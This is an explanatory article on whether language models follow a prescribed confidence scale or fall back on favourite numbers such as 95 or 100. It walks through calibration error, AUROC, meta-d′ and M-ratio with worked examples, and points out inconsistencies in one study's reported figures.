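# Do language models follow the confidence scale they are given, or their own preferred numbers?

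## What does it mean to follow a prescribed confidence scale?

Some of the answers that large language models give are wrong, and the wrong ones usually read as smoothly as the right ones. Users and developers therefore often ask the model to also give a number, most commonly between 0 and 100, for how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers call this number verbalized confidence. In an early version of the practice, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to attach statements such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence" to its own answers, as described in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*.

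Models can verbalize confidence in words as well as numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models ten phrases to choose from, each assigned a probability range, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Looser methods interpret whatever hedge the model writes. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "I am not very sure", which a rule or a second model might convert to 0.3. Numerical scales are more useful for studying what lies behind a report, because a researcher can change the endpoints, keep the questions the same, and calculate where each report should fall.

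The exercise is worthwhile because the reports look suspicious. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, used only eight different confidence values over a whole set of film-review sentences, and that more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. The model may have had good grounds for reporting 95% that often, or 95 may just be a number it tends to write. We can't tell which from reports on a scale from 0 to 100.

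### Why ask for a number at all

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Since the model already computes these probabilities, it may seem odd to ask it to write out a confidence number as well.

One reason is that token probabilities are often unavailable. Seven of the nine models tested in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) did not expose them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what the large companies offer. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities. Google's Gemini returned them in version 2.5 Pro but stopped in 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most 5 candidate tokens, compared with 20 for GPT-4.1.

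Token probabilities also measure something slightly different from confidence in an answer, because they give the chance of one particular string after one particular text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt the models had been given when they wrote them. So even a developer with full access has to decide which figure to trust.

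A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This works with any model but takes more computation. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, measuring agreement over four samples took 4 times as much computation as a bare answer, while an answer with a stated confidence took 1.7 times as much. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) point out in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* that ordinary chatbot users typically see the stated confidence but none of the statistics behind it.

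Following the prescribed scale does not make the stated number trustworthy. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* describes the main concern, which is that the number may reflect a communication style the model has learned rather than its actual state of knowledge.

### How the number gets written

Suppose that every number from 0 to N is a single token. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a way to train models to state their confidence, sets out the step from there. At the point where the number is due, the model computes a raw score f_i (a "logit") for each candidate number i, and the scores turn into probabilities by the formula

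q_i = exp(f_i) / [exp(f_0) + exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_N)].

If one number's raw score is 2 higher than another's, the model is about 7.4 times as likely to choose it. Some models write numbers digit by digit rather than whole, so "95" is a "9" followed by a "5", each with its own set of probabilities.

Experimenters often set the model to choose the most probable token every time. Under this setting, if a model gives 95 a probability of 0.36, 90 a probability of 0.34 and 92 the remaining 0.30, it prints 95, just as it would if 95 had a probability of 0.99. A change of scale could therefore shift the probabilities a lot without changing the printed number.

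The raw scores depend on the model's training and on all the text so far, including the question, the instruction about the scale and the answer just written. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–73 alters only a token or two of the instruction, but that change has to shift the probabilities of the number tokens to the right place. In a model that writes numbers digit by digit, the shift has to happen by the first digit, since a report that would have begun with 9 must now begin with 6 or 7. A model that writes out its working first could convert the number there, but it can't do this if the prompt allows only the bare number.

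### The prescribed range

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, whose experiments vary the confidence scale in several ways, supply a convenient notation. The prompt names a lowest value l and a highest value u, which together form the prescribed range [l, u], and the model must report an integer c within it. To compare reports across ranges, they convert each one to normalized confidence:

ĉ = (c − l) / (u − l).

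Normalizing a report means subtracting the bottom of the range and dividing by the range's width, so the bottom becomes 0, the midpoint 0.5 and the top 1. On [0, 100], this is the same as dividing by 100. On other ranges, the subtraction matters. A report of 60 on [60, 100] normalizes to 0, while dividing by 100 would give 0.6. On the scale from 1 to 10, which *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) used with worded endpoints, a 9 normalizes to 0.889, while dividing by 10 would give 0.9.

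The prompt also has to define the endpoints. Every prompt in Dai and Wang says that l means "no confidence at all" and u means "absolute certainty". Without these definitions, 95 on [60, 100] could reasonably mean a 95% chance, with the range only ruling out answers below 60. With them, 60 means no confidence, so 95 expresses less confidence than a 95% chance. Percentages are such a common way to express confidence that a sentence of instruction may not be enough to override the percentage reading. A model that repeats 95 might therefore be misinterpreting the scale rather than favouring a token, and the number alone does not show which.

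### What each hypothesis predicts

The rescaling hypothesis is that the model has an internal estimate p of the chance that its answer is correct, and that on a scale from l to u it reports l + p(u − l), rounded to an integer. We can call p a "belief" without implying anything about experience. If the model reports a belief as 95 on [0, 100], it should report the same belief as 98 on [60, 100], because 60 + 0.95 × 40 = 98. It should report about 69 on [0, 73] and about 36 on [3, 38].

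The number-preference hypothesis is that the model tends to output certain numbers, such as 95, whatever the question or the range. The model would then keep reporting 95 whenever the range includes it, and otherwise would report either a nearby round number within the range or a number outside it.

| Range | Report under rescaling | Report under number preference | Normalized value under number preference |
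|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 100] | 95 | 95 | 0.95 |
| [20, 100] | 96 | 95 | 0.94 |
| [60, 100] | 98 | 95 | 0.875 |
| [0, 73] | 69 | 70, or a number above 73 | 0.96 for 70 |
| [3, 38] | 36 | 35, or a number above 38 | 0.91 for 35 |

The model printed 95 on both scales, but on the new scale 95 normalizes to a lower value, (95 − 60) / 40 = 0.875. An observer who saw only the normalized values would think the model had become less confident.

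On the last two ranges, the hypotheses predict nearly the same number (69 against 70, and 36 against 35), so a single report can't distinguish them. The pattern over many reports is more informative. If a model's reports cluster at 90, 95 and 100 on the ordinary scale, rescaling should move the clusters to 66, 69 and 73 on [0, 73], none of which is a multiple of five. A preference for round numbers would produce 65s and 70s. Reports of 100 don't distinguish the hypotheses on any range that ends at 100, because both predict another 100.

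A model that rescales its confidence as instructed will not necessarily spread its answers over the whole of the new range. If its reports ran from 90 to 100 on a scale of 0 to 100, they took up a tenth of that scale. Rescaled to [60, 100], they run from 96 to 100, which is again a tenth. A model that ignores the instruction and keeps reporting 90 to 100 covers more of the new range, a quarter of it. A cluster near the ceiling is therefore not evidence against rescaling by itself, and has to be compared with the position and width of the cluster on the old scale.

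In practice, models may follow the scale only partly. A model could adjust part of the way and print 96 or 97 on [60, 100]. It could also convert correctly and then round to a familiar number, which turns 98 into 100, 69 into 70 and 36 into 35. On [0, 73] and [3, 38], this looks the same as a plain preference for nearby round numbers. Or it could rescale on some questions and repeat its usual number on others. An average over all questions would then describe neither kind of answer.

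Reports might also crowd near the top of any range, which neither hypothesis predicts. A model that reported 95 on the ordinary scale would then report 99 or 100 on [60, 100], 72 or 73 on [0, 73], and 37 or 38 on [3, 38]. These reports change with the endpoints, so a fixed preference for familiar numbers can't explain them, but they don't keep their old relative position on the scale either. When the lower endpoint rises from 0 to 60, the normalized value of a report that was originally 95 stays at 0.95 under rescaling, drops to 0.875 under number preference, and rises towards 1 under crowding.

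### Obeying the range, ranking answers and stating a probability

Whether a model's confidence numbers stay within the prescribed range, whether they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and whether they match the probability of being right are three separate questions. For example, a model that reports 98 for every question on a [60, 100] scale stays within the range, but its numbers don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it is right 95% of the time, its numbers are still close to the right probability on average.

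A model can follow a scale weakly, by staying within its range, or strongly, by also adjusting its numbers to what the endpoints mean. A model that still reports 95 when the scale changes to [60, 100] follows it only weakly, because it ignores the meaning of the new lower endpoint. Reports outside the range fail even the weak test, and they are easily lost from the data. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes any stated probability outside 0 to 1. That is sensible in a study of uncertainty, but in a study of scale-following it would remove the clearest failures.

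Researchers have standard measures for the other two matters, and ten answers can show how they work. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 95 on five answers and gets four right, 80 on three answers and gets two right, and 60 on two answers and gets one right.

Calibration error (ECE, for "expected calibration error") compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weights each gap by the group's share of the answers:

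- 95s: confidence 0.95, accuracy 0.80, gap 0.15, weight 0.5, contribution 0.075
- 80s: confidence 0.80, accuracy 0.67, gap 0.13, weight 0.3, contribution 0.040
- 60s: confidence 0.60, accuracy 0.50, gap 0.10, weight 0.2, contribution 0.020

The sum is 0.135, and it would be 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. As Kim and Kang note, ECE treats the confidence score as a probability of being correct. This doesn't quite fit a scale with worded endpoints. A model with "no confidence at all" in its choice among four options will still be right about one time in four, but the formula treats its report as a probability of zero.

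AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Seven of the ten answers are right and three are wrong, which makes 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 10 pairs, the two tie in 7, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 4. AUROC is therefore (10 + 3.5) / 21, or 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

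Models do not use the whole confidence scale, so ties are common and the rule for handling them can decide the result. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives credit only when the right answer has strictly higher confidence than the wrong one. For these ten answers, it yields 10/21, or 0.48, which makes a model that is slightly better than chance look slightly worse than chance.

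AUROC can improve without calibration improving. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence better and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73. Calibration error worsened from 0.10 to 0.18, but only the AUROC gain was statistically significant.

Now suppose the prompt changes the scale to [60, 100] and the ten answers stay the same. The third row below shows one possible form of crowding, in which the 95s and 80s all become 100 and the 60s become 84.

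| Behaviour on [60, 100] | Reports for the three groups | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | 98, 92, 84 | 0.135 | 0.64 |
| Unchanged numbers | 95, 80, 60 | 0.188 | 0.64 |
| Crowding at the top | 100, 100, 84 | 0.220 | 0.60 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so it cannot detect a failure to rescale. It is the same for the model that rescaled and the model that ignored the new endpoint. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, prefer AUROC for stated confidence that may be on the wrong scale because it depends only on order. When reports crowd together, AUROC falls only because reports that used to differ have become ties.

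If a model prints the same numbers on a new scale, its calibration error still changes, but whether it rises or falls depends on how overconfident the model was to begin with. For the five answers at 95 alone, the gap is 0.15 on [0, 100]. If the model still prints 95 on [60, 100], its normalized confidence drops to 0.875 and the gap halves to 0.075.

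## How do models use the ordinary scale from 0 to 100?

Before changing the range, Dai and Wang measured a baseline for six models on the scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are commercial. The other four have publicly available weights: Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick and the smaller LLaMA-4-Scout, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B.

Each model answered 1,000 questions from MMLU (a four-option exam covering 57 subjects), 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K, and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. It had to give an answer and then its confidence as an integer from 0 to 100, where 0 meant no confidence at all and 100 meant absolute certainty. Replies had to contain only an answer line and a confidence line, except that on GSM8K a worked solution could come before the answer. No prompt included an instruction to explain the confidence or reason about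 it. The prompt needed the word "integer" because about 8% of replies in pilot runs without it gave decimals or ranges such as 85–90. The temperature was 0, so the models always printed their most probable token.

| Model | Favourite value (share) | Top three values | Integers used | Entropy (bits) | Right at favourite value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 1.88 | 79% | 0.84 |
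| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 1.71 | 76% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 1.42 | 85% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 1.12 | 83% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 1.01 | 71% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 0.95 | 79% | 0.79 |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next report is. It would be 0 bits for a model that always gave the same number and 6.66 bits for one that used all 101 integers equally often. An entropy of 1.88 bits corresponds to an even choice among about four numbers, and 0.95 bits to an even choice between about two. Multiples of five made up between 88.7% and 96.5% of each model's reports, compared with the 21% expected if a model used every integer equally often.

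The favourite value depends more on the model than on the questions. Each model had the same favourite on all three datasets, even though the datasets were not equally hard. GPT-5.2 got 85% of the MMLU questions right and 74% of the TruthfulQA questions, but it reported 95 on 40.8% of the MMLU questions and 42.4% of the TruthfulQA questions. Qwen3-30B's accuracy dropped from 72% on MMLU to 58% on TruthfulQA, while its share of 100s rose from 53.4% to 57.2%. Part of this may be due to TruthfulQA, whose questions target misconceptions that a model could hold with real confidence. But on GSM8K, which contains ordinary maths problems, all six models were also less accurate than on MMLU and reported their favourite value slightly more often.

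Each model's favourite value was higher than its accuracy on the answers it gave that value. The gap ranged from 10 points for GPT-5.2 to 29 for Qwen3-30B. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, which means "absolutely certain".

Some of the clustering could come from temperature 0, at which a model always gives its most probable number. Dai and Wang checked this by running GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick on MMLU at temperature 1, at which models sample numbers in proportion to their probabilities. Multiples of five still made up 88.1% and 81.4% of the reports, respectively, so most of the preference for round numbers is in the probabilities themselves.

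### Do the reports still rank the answers?

A model could use only three numbers and still give the higher ones to its better answers. Dai and Wang report AUROC values between 0.74 and 0.88 and conclude that the clustered scores still roughly rank the answers. For two of the six models, however, the reported AUROC is impossible given the paper's other figures.

Take 1,000 answers from Gemini. By the overall figures, 780 are right and 220 are wrong. Gemini rates 684 of them 100, and since 79% of those are right, that group contains 540 right answers and 144 wrong ones. The remaining 76 wrong answers have lower ratings. In the best possible case, those 76 rank below every right answer. The 144 wrong answers at 100 can't rank below anything. They tie with the 540 right answers at 100 and beat the 240 right answers with lower ratings. Counting a tie as one half, the highest possible AUROC is

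(76 × 780 + 144 × 540 × 0.5) / (220 × 780) = 0.57.

The reported value is 0.79. The separate figures for the three datasets give slightly higher maximums, but none above 0.64. For Qwen3-30B, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.64 from the overall figures and 0.71 on the most favourable dataset, while the reported value is 0.74. The other four models' most common values are below 100, so better answers could receive values above the cluster, and this argument does not rule out the AUROCs reported for those models.

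All six reported entropies are also lower than the shares in the table allow. If 68.4% of Gemini's reports fall on one value and 92.1% on three, the entropy must be at least 1.37 bits however the remaining reports are arranged, but the reported figure is 0.95. The overall accuracies don't quite match the dataset results either. Qwen3-30B's three accuracies average 64%, while the summary figure is 68%. The shares of the favourite values do agree with the dataset results, and they are the most reliable part of the baseline.

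These problems also affect a claim about metacognition, the ability to judge one's own answers. Dai and Wang observe that models with lower entropy tend to have a lower M-ratio, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers relative to task performance. GPT-5.2 is an exception, with the highest M-ratio (0.92) but only the third-highest entropy, behind both LLaMA models. Across the six models, the rank correlation between entropy and M-ratio is 0.66. The faulty entropies do not affect this number, since the top-three shares put the models in the same order. But with only six models, unrelated quantities would produce a rank correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 18% of the time. Accuracy has a slightly higher rank correlation with M-ratio, at 0.71. The baseline therefore gives little reason to think that clustering itself is associated with poor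 self-monitoring.

### Clustering in other models

Studies other than Dai and Wang's also find clustering. Reviewing early work on stated confidence in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) notes that Tian and colleagues (2023) found systematic overconfidence when they simply asked models for a number, and that Xiong and colleagues (2024) found persistent miscalibration across several ways of asking. More recent studies show that some models use little of the scale.

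The most extreme case is Google's Gemma 4 31B. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested it, without its reasoning mode, on 500 science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question. After the model answered each question, a separate prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked for its confidence as an integer from 0 to 100, mentioning 70 as the number for moderate confidence. More than 98% of the reports were exactly 100. None of the four models in this part of the study got more than 49.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, so Gemma 4 was wrong on more than half of them.

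The same model gave more varied numbers on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and Kumaran could analyse those numbers normally. How much the numbers cluster therefore depends on the task as well as the model. The study's main result is that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. This result concerns what the numbers express rather than how they are distributed.

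Small models' reports also cluster heavily. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 trivia questions. The prompt asked for a percentage from 0 to 100 after the answer and did not define the endpoints. On average, 91.7% of the reports were 95 or higher, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. Two models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, never reported a number below 50 in more than 500 answers. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. In the study on distilling self-consistency, Cacioli found that 97.7% of Gemma 3 4B's reports were at the ceiling, although the model answered only 57.2% of 1,000 trivia questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.554.

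These AUROCs are well below most of Dai and Wang's, and Kumaran's numeric reports did no better, with values between 0.51 and 0.68. The studies used different models and questions, so they aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that the reports usually contain some ranking information, but there may be much less of it than AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 imply. Cacioli also points out that when nearly all reports are at the top of the scale, AUROC depends on the few that aren't. If 97% of answers get the same number, a system can't use that number to decide which of them to check.

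Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models sometimes report high confidence on questions they choose not to answer. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, collected 15,000 confidence reports from five of these models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 13,121 of the reports (87%) were 90 or higher. The researchers also let the models answer or pass under a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive whenever p is above two thirds. A model that really estimated its chance at 90% should therefore always answer, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had reported 90 or more. They may have misunderstood the scoring rule, or the 90 may never have been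 an estimate of p.

Larger and newer systems still give high numbers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six leading laboratories on question answering and found that they routinely reported confidence of 90 to 100. In the condition with buried evidence, 120 of 167 wrong answers had confidence above 80, and only 15 had confidence below 50. These figures are more direct evidence of overconfidence than of clustering, because they don't show how many different values the models used.

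There is less evidence on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) interrupted such a model and asked it to rate its partial solution from 0 to 99. The model typically chose 98 or 99. Since 100 was unavailable, a model that preferred round numbers should have chosen 95 or 90, so this result looks more like the crowding at the top of the range described earlier. It is not decisive, because 99 is itself a familiar way to express near-certainty and the paper tested no other scale for comparison.

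One of Cacioli's seven small models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also wrote out its reasoning. Most reports on this scale are at the ceiling, but this model's confidence still tended to be lower after longer reasoning, with a rank correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after Cacioli adjusted for question difficulty.

### Why clustering makes calibration error unstable

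Researchers usually compute calibration error by dividing the scale into ten bins of equal width. When most reports are 90, 95 or 100, most of the bins are empty or nearly empty, and the result depends on how the bin edges divide a few common values. A report of 90 falls exactly on an edge, so the software has to assign it to the bin above or below.

Suppose a model gives 40 answers a confidence of 90 and gets 37 of them right, and gives 60 answers a confidence of 100 and gets 57 right. If the 90s go into the lower bin, the two groups stay separate. The 90s are underconfident by 0.025 and the 100s are overconfident by 0.05, so calibration error is 0.4 × 0.025 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.04. If the 90s go into the upper bin, all 100 answers form one group with an average confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.94, so calibration error is 0.02. The error halves because the underconfidence at 90 cancels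 part of the overconfidence at 100.

The number of bins matters for the same reason. Going from ten bins to twenty splits each bin in half, which can undo such cancellations but can't create new ones, so calibration error can only rise or stay the same. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang report an error of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. The last figure is 24% higher than the first, although they describe the difference in the text as about 13%. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the error rises from 0.115 to 0.145.

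An alternative is to use equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of answers. With ten of these, GPT-5.2's calibration error on MMLU falls from 0.082 to 0.051 and LLaMA-4-Maverick's falls from 0.115 to 0.078, although the answers and reports are the same. On a scale from 0 to 20, the two methods differ by less than 0.01 for both models, which is consistent with clustering being the cause of the disagreement.

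Equal-mass bins do not settle which figure is right. On MMLU, 40.8% of GPT-5.2's reports are 95, so 95s must fill about four of the ten bins, and the confidence values cannot determine which of these answers goes in which bin. For a model that uses only 21 different integers, it would be simpler to group answers by reported value, or just to publish the accuracy at the most common values.

For the most heavily clustered models, calibration error adds almost no information beyond the accuracy of the answers given the most common rating. Gemini rates 68.4% of its answers 100 and gets 79% of those right, so these answers alone contribute 0.684 × 0.21 = 0.144 of its total calibration error of 0.15.

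A model that always reports the same confidence can match its average accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues found something close to this in the Qwen2.5 models. They compared the models' stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Stated confidence was expressed as one of five phrases and converted to probabilities. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, stated confidence had the lower calibration error, 0.033 against 0.068 with ten bins. But agreement was twice as good at sorting the questions into groups with different accuracy. Stated confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed near the models' average accuracy. The number of bins again affected the results. A third measure, computed from the models' internal activations, had an error of 0.034 with ten bins, almost the same as stated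 confidence, but 0.050 with fifteen.

Changing the range also moves the bin edges relative to the cluster. If a model keeps reporting 95 on [60, 100], those reports fall into a different bin, possibly grouped with different reports. So when calibration error changes with the range, some of the change may come from the bins.

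## Does a scale with fewer steps give better confidence reports?

If a model uses only about 20 of the 101 numbers on its scale, a shorter scale might lose nothing, and might even help because it has fewer familiar round numbers. Dai and Wang tested this by keeping the worded endpoints and asking for an integer from 0 to a maximum of 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For this experiment they added a seventh model, Meta's older Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

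| Scale | Size of one step, in points out of 100 | Average meta-d′ | Average M-ratio | GPT-5.2 M-ratio | Qwen3-30B M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 5] | 20 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| [0, 10] | 10 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| [0, 20] | 5 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| [0, 50] | 2 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| [0, 100] | 1 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

All seven models had their highest M-ratio on [0, 20] and their lowest on [0, 5]. The advantage of [0, 20] over [0, 100] was statistically significant for each model. The choice of scale changed the six main models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Dai and Wang therefore recommend [0, 20] as an alternative to the usual scale. It has 21 values, far more than the five to seven that they cite as best for people.

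The result is a little surprising because the 21 values of [0, 20] correspond exactly to the multiples of five on [0, 100], which already made up about nine tenths of the models' reports. A model that rescaled its reports exactly would give nearly the same information on both scales, so any real gain must come from models choosing differently on the shorter scale. Whether there is a real gain depends on what the two metrics in the table measure.

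### How meta-d′ and M-ratio work

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed meta-d′ to measure how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. They argued that a person's readiness to report high confidence and their skill at the task both distorted existing measures.

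The method starts with the task. Suppose a listener has to say whether a faint tone is present. She says "present" on 84% of the trials with a tone and on 16% of the trials without one. Signal detection theory assumes that each trial gives her some amount of internal evidence, which varies along a normal curve, and that the curve sits higher when there is a tone. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′:

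d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = z(0.84) − z(0.16) = 2.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 becomes about −1.

The listener then rates her confidence as high or low. H2 is the share of her right answers that she rates high, and F2 is the share of her wrong answers that she rates high. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, explain why the same formula does not work for these proportions, where it would give z(H2) − z(F2), a quantity called type 2 d′. The formula assumes that the evidence follows normal curves. If the evidence for "tone" and "no tone" does, the evidence behind right and wrong answers can't.

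Meta-d′ avoids the problem by working backwards from a listener's confidence ratings to the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce them. An ideal observer uses all the evidence behind a decision when rating it, so the theory can predict the ratings from d′ and the listener's decision point. In an example from Maniscalco and Lau, an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than one standard deviation from the decision point. This observer is highly confident in 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones. A real listener with the same decision point and the same two percentages would have a meta-d′ of 2.

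The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. A ratio of 1 means confidence is as informative as task performance allows. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence is lost between the decision and the confidence rating.

### What Dai and Wang's ratio measures

The meta-d′ method needs a task with two kinds of stimulus. Maniscalco's *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* provides a fitting program that takes as input how often a person gave each response to each kind. MMLU questions have four options and GSM8K maths problems have no fixed options, so neither has the two kinds of stimulus needed to calculate d′.

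Dai and Wang describe meta-d′ much as Maniscalco and Lau do, but their formula, z(H2) − z(F2), is the one for type 2 d′. For the ideal observer above, type 2 d′ is z(0.59) − z(0.14), or 1.30, while meta-d′ is 2. Their formula for d′ also uses the confidence reports, and they describe d′ as the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, which is what meta-d′ is supposed to measure.

The published numbers support the suspicion that the paper's d′ does not measure task performance. Dividing meta-d′ by the M-ratio gives the d′ the paper must have used. On the 0–100 scale, this d′ lies between 1.87 and 2.07 for all six main models on all three datasets, although accuracy ranges from 58% to 85%. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5.2 gets 74% of the questions right and Qwen3-30B gets 58%, yet d′ is about 1.9 for both. In a two-choice task with no bias towards either answer, d′ would be 0.40 at 58%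 accuracy and 2.07 at 85%. The exact values would differ for four-option questions, but a measure of task performance should still rise clearly with accuracy.

The M-ratio in this study is therefore close to half of the reported meta-d′ and corrects little for how hard a task is for a model. GPT-5.2's M-ratio of 0.92 does not mean that 8% of its evidence failed to reach the confidence report.

The small variations in d′ also affect the comparison of scales. Since accuracy hardly changed, d′ should have stayed the same for each model. For LLaMA-4-Scout, it falls from 2.00 on [0, 100] to 1.87 on [0, 20], while accuracy rises slightly from 72.0% to 72.6%. If d′ had stayed at 2.00, Scout's M-ratio would have risen from 0.76 to 0.78 instead of the reported 0.83. Across the seven models, about a quarter of the average gain in M-ratio comes from the change in d′, its denominator. The rest comes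 from meta-d′, which rises on average from 1.51 to 1.59. By meta-d′, the ordinary scale is also second best of the five, ahead of [0, 50] and [0, 10].

### The cut-off for high confidence

To calculate H2 and F2, Dai and Wang count a model's confidence report as high if its normalized value is above a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95, and as low otherwise. They say they will report results for both cut-offs, but their tables give only one value per scale and don't state which cut-off was used.

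| Scale | High if above 0.9 | High if above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 5] | 5 | 5 |
| [0, 10] | 10 | 10 |
| [0, 20] | 19 or 20 | 20 |
| [0, 50] | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| [0, 100] | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

Because the measure sorts reports into only two groups, it ignores the extra detail in a finer scale. If a model gives its better answers 80 and its worse ones 30, the difference is lost, since both count as low. Maniscalco and Lau's method can use every level, because a scale with ten levels can be divided into high and low in nine ways, and the fit can include them all. The poor result for [0, 5] is equally hard to interpret. It may show that six values are too few, or only that dividing the scale at its top value works badly for these models.

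Type 2 d′ depends on how many answers count as high confidence, which makes a fixed cut-off matter more. Fleming and Lau warn that a person's general tendency to report high confidence distorts the measure. The three rows below show the size of this distortion for an ideal observer. The observer's d′ of 2 and the evidence are the same in each row, and only the amount of evidence required for high confidence changes.

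| Answers counted as high | H2 | F2 | z(H2) − z(F2) | Meta-d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 82% | 42% | 1.12 | 2 |
| 52% | 59% | 14% | 1.30 | 2 |
| 31% | 37% | 4% | 1.42 | 2 |

Type 2 d′ rises by 0.30 between the first row and the last, even though the observer's insight into its own answers is perfect throughout. A fall in the share of answers counted as high from 52% to about 38% would be enough to produce the average gain of 0.08 that Dai and Wang report for [0, 20]. In their data, a single favourite number makes up 36% to 68% of a model's reports, so a change in how the model writes that number could easily produce a gain of this size.

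Language models are less regular than the ideal observer, and the direction of the change then depends on how accurate the answers at the favourite number are. Suppose a model whose favourite is 90 gets 800 questions right and 200 wrong:

- At 100, it has 240 right answers and 10 wrong ones.
- At 90, it has 440 right answers and 50 wrong ones.
- At 80, it has 120 right answers and 140 wrong ones.

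On [0, 100] with a cut-off of 0.9, only the 100s count as high, and type 2 d′ is z(0.30) − z(0.05) = 1.12. On [0, 20], exact rescaling turns 90 into 18, which is still low, so type 2 d′ stays at 1.12. But if the model writes 19 for the answers it had scored 90, they all become high, and type 2 d′ rises to z(0.85) − z(0.30) = 1.56. The order of the answers hasn't changed, so AUROC stays at 0.80. If the model had 360 right answers and 90 wrong ones at 90, and the rest at 80, writing 19 instead of 18 would have lowered type 2 d′ from 1.12 to 0.67. On [0, 5], 90 corresponds to 4.5, so the model has to round up or down.

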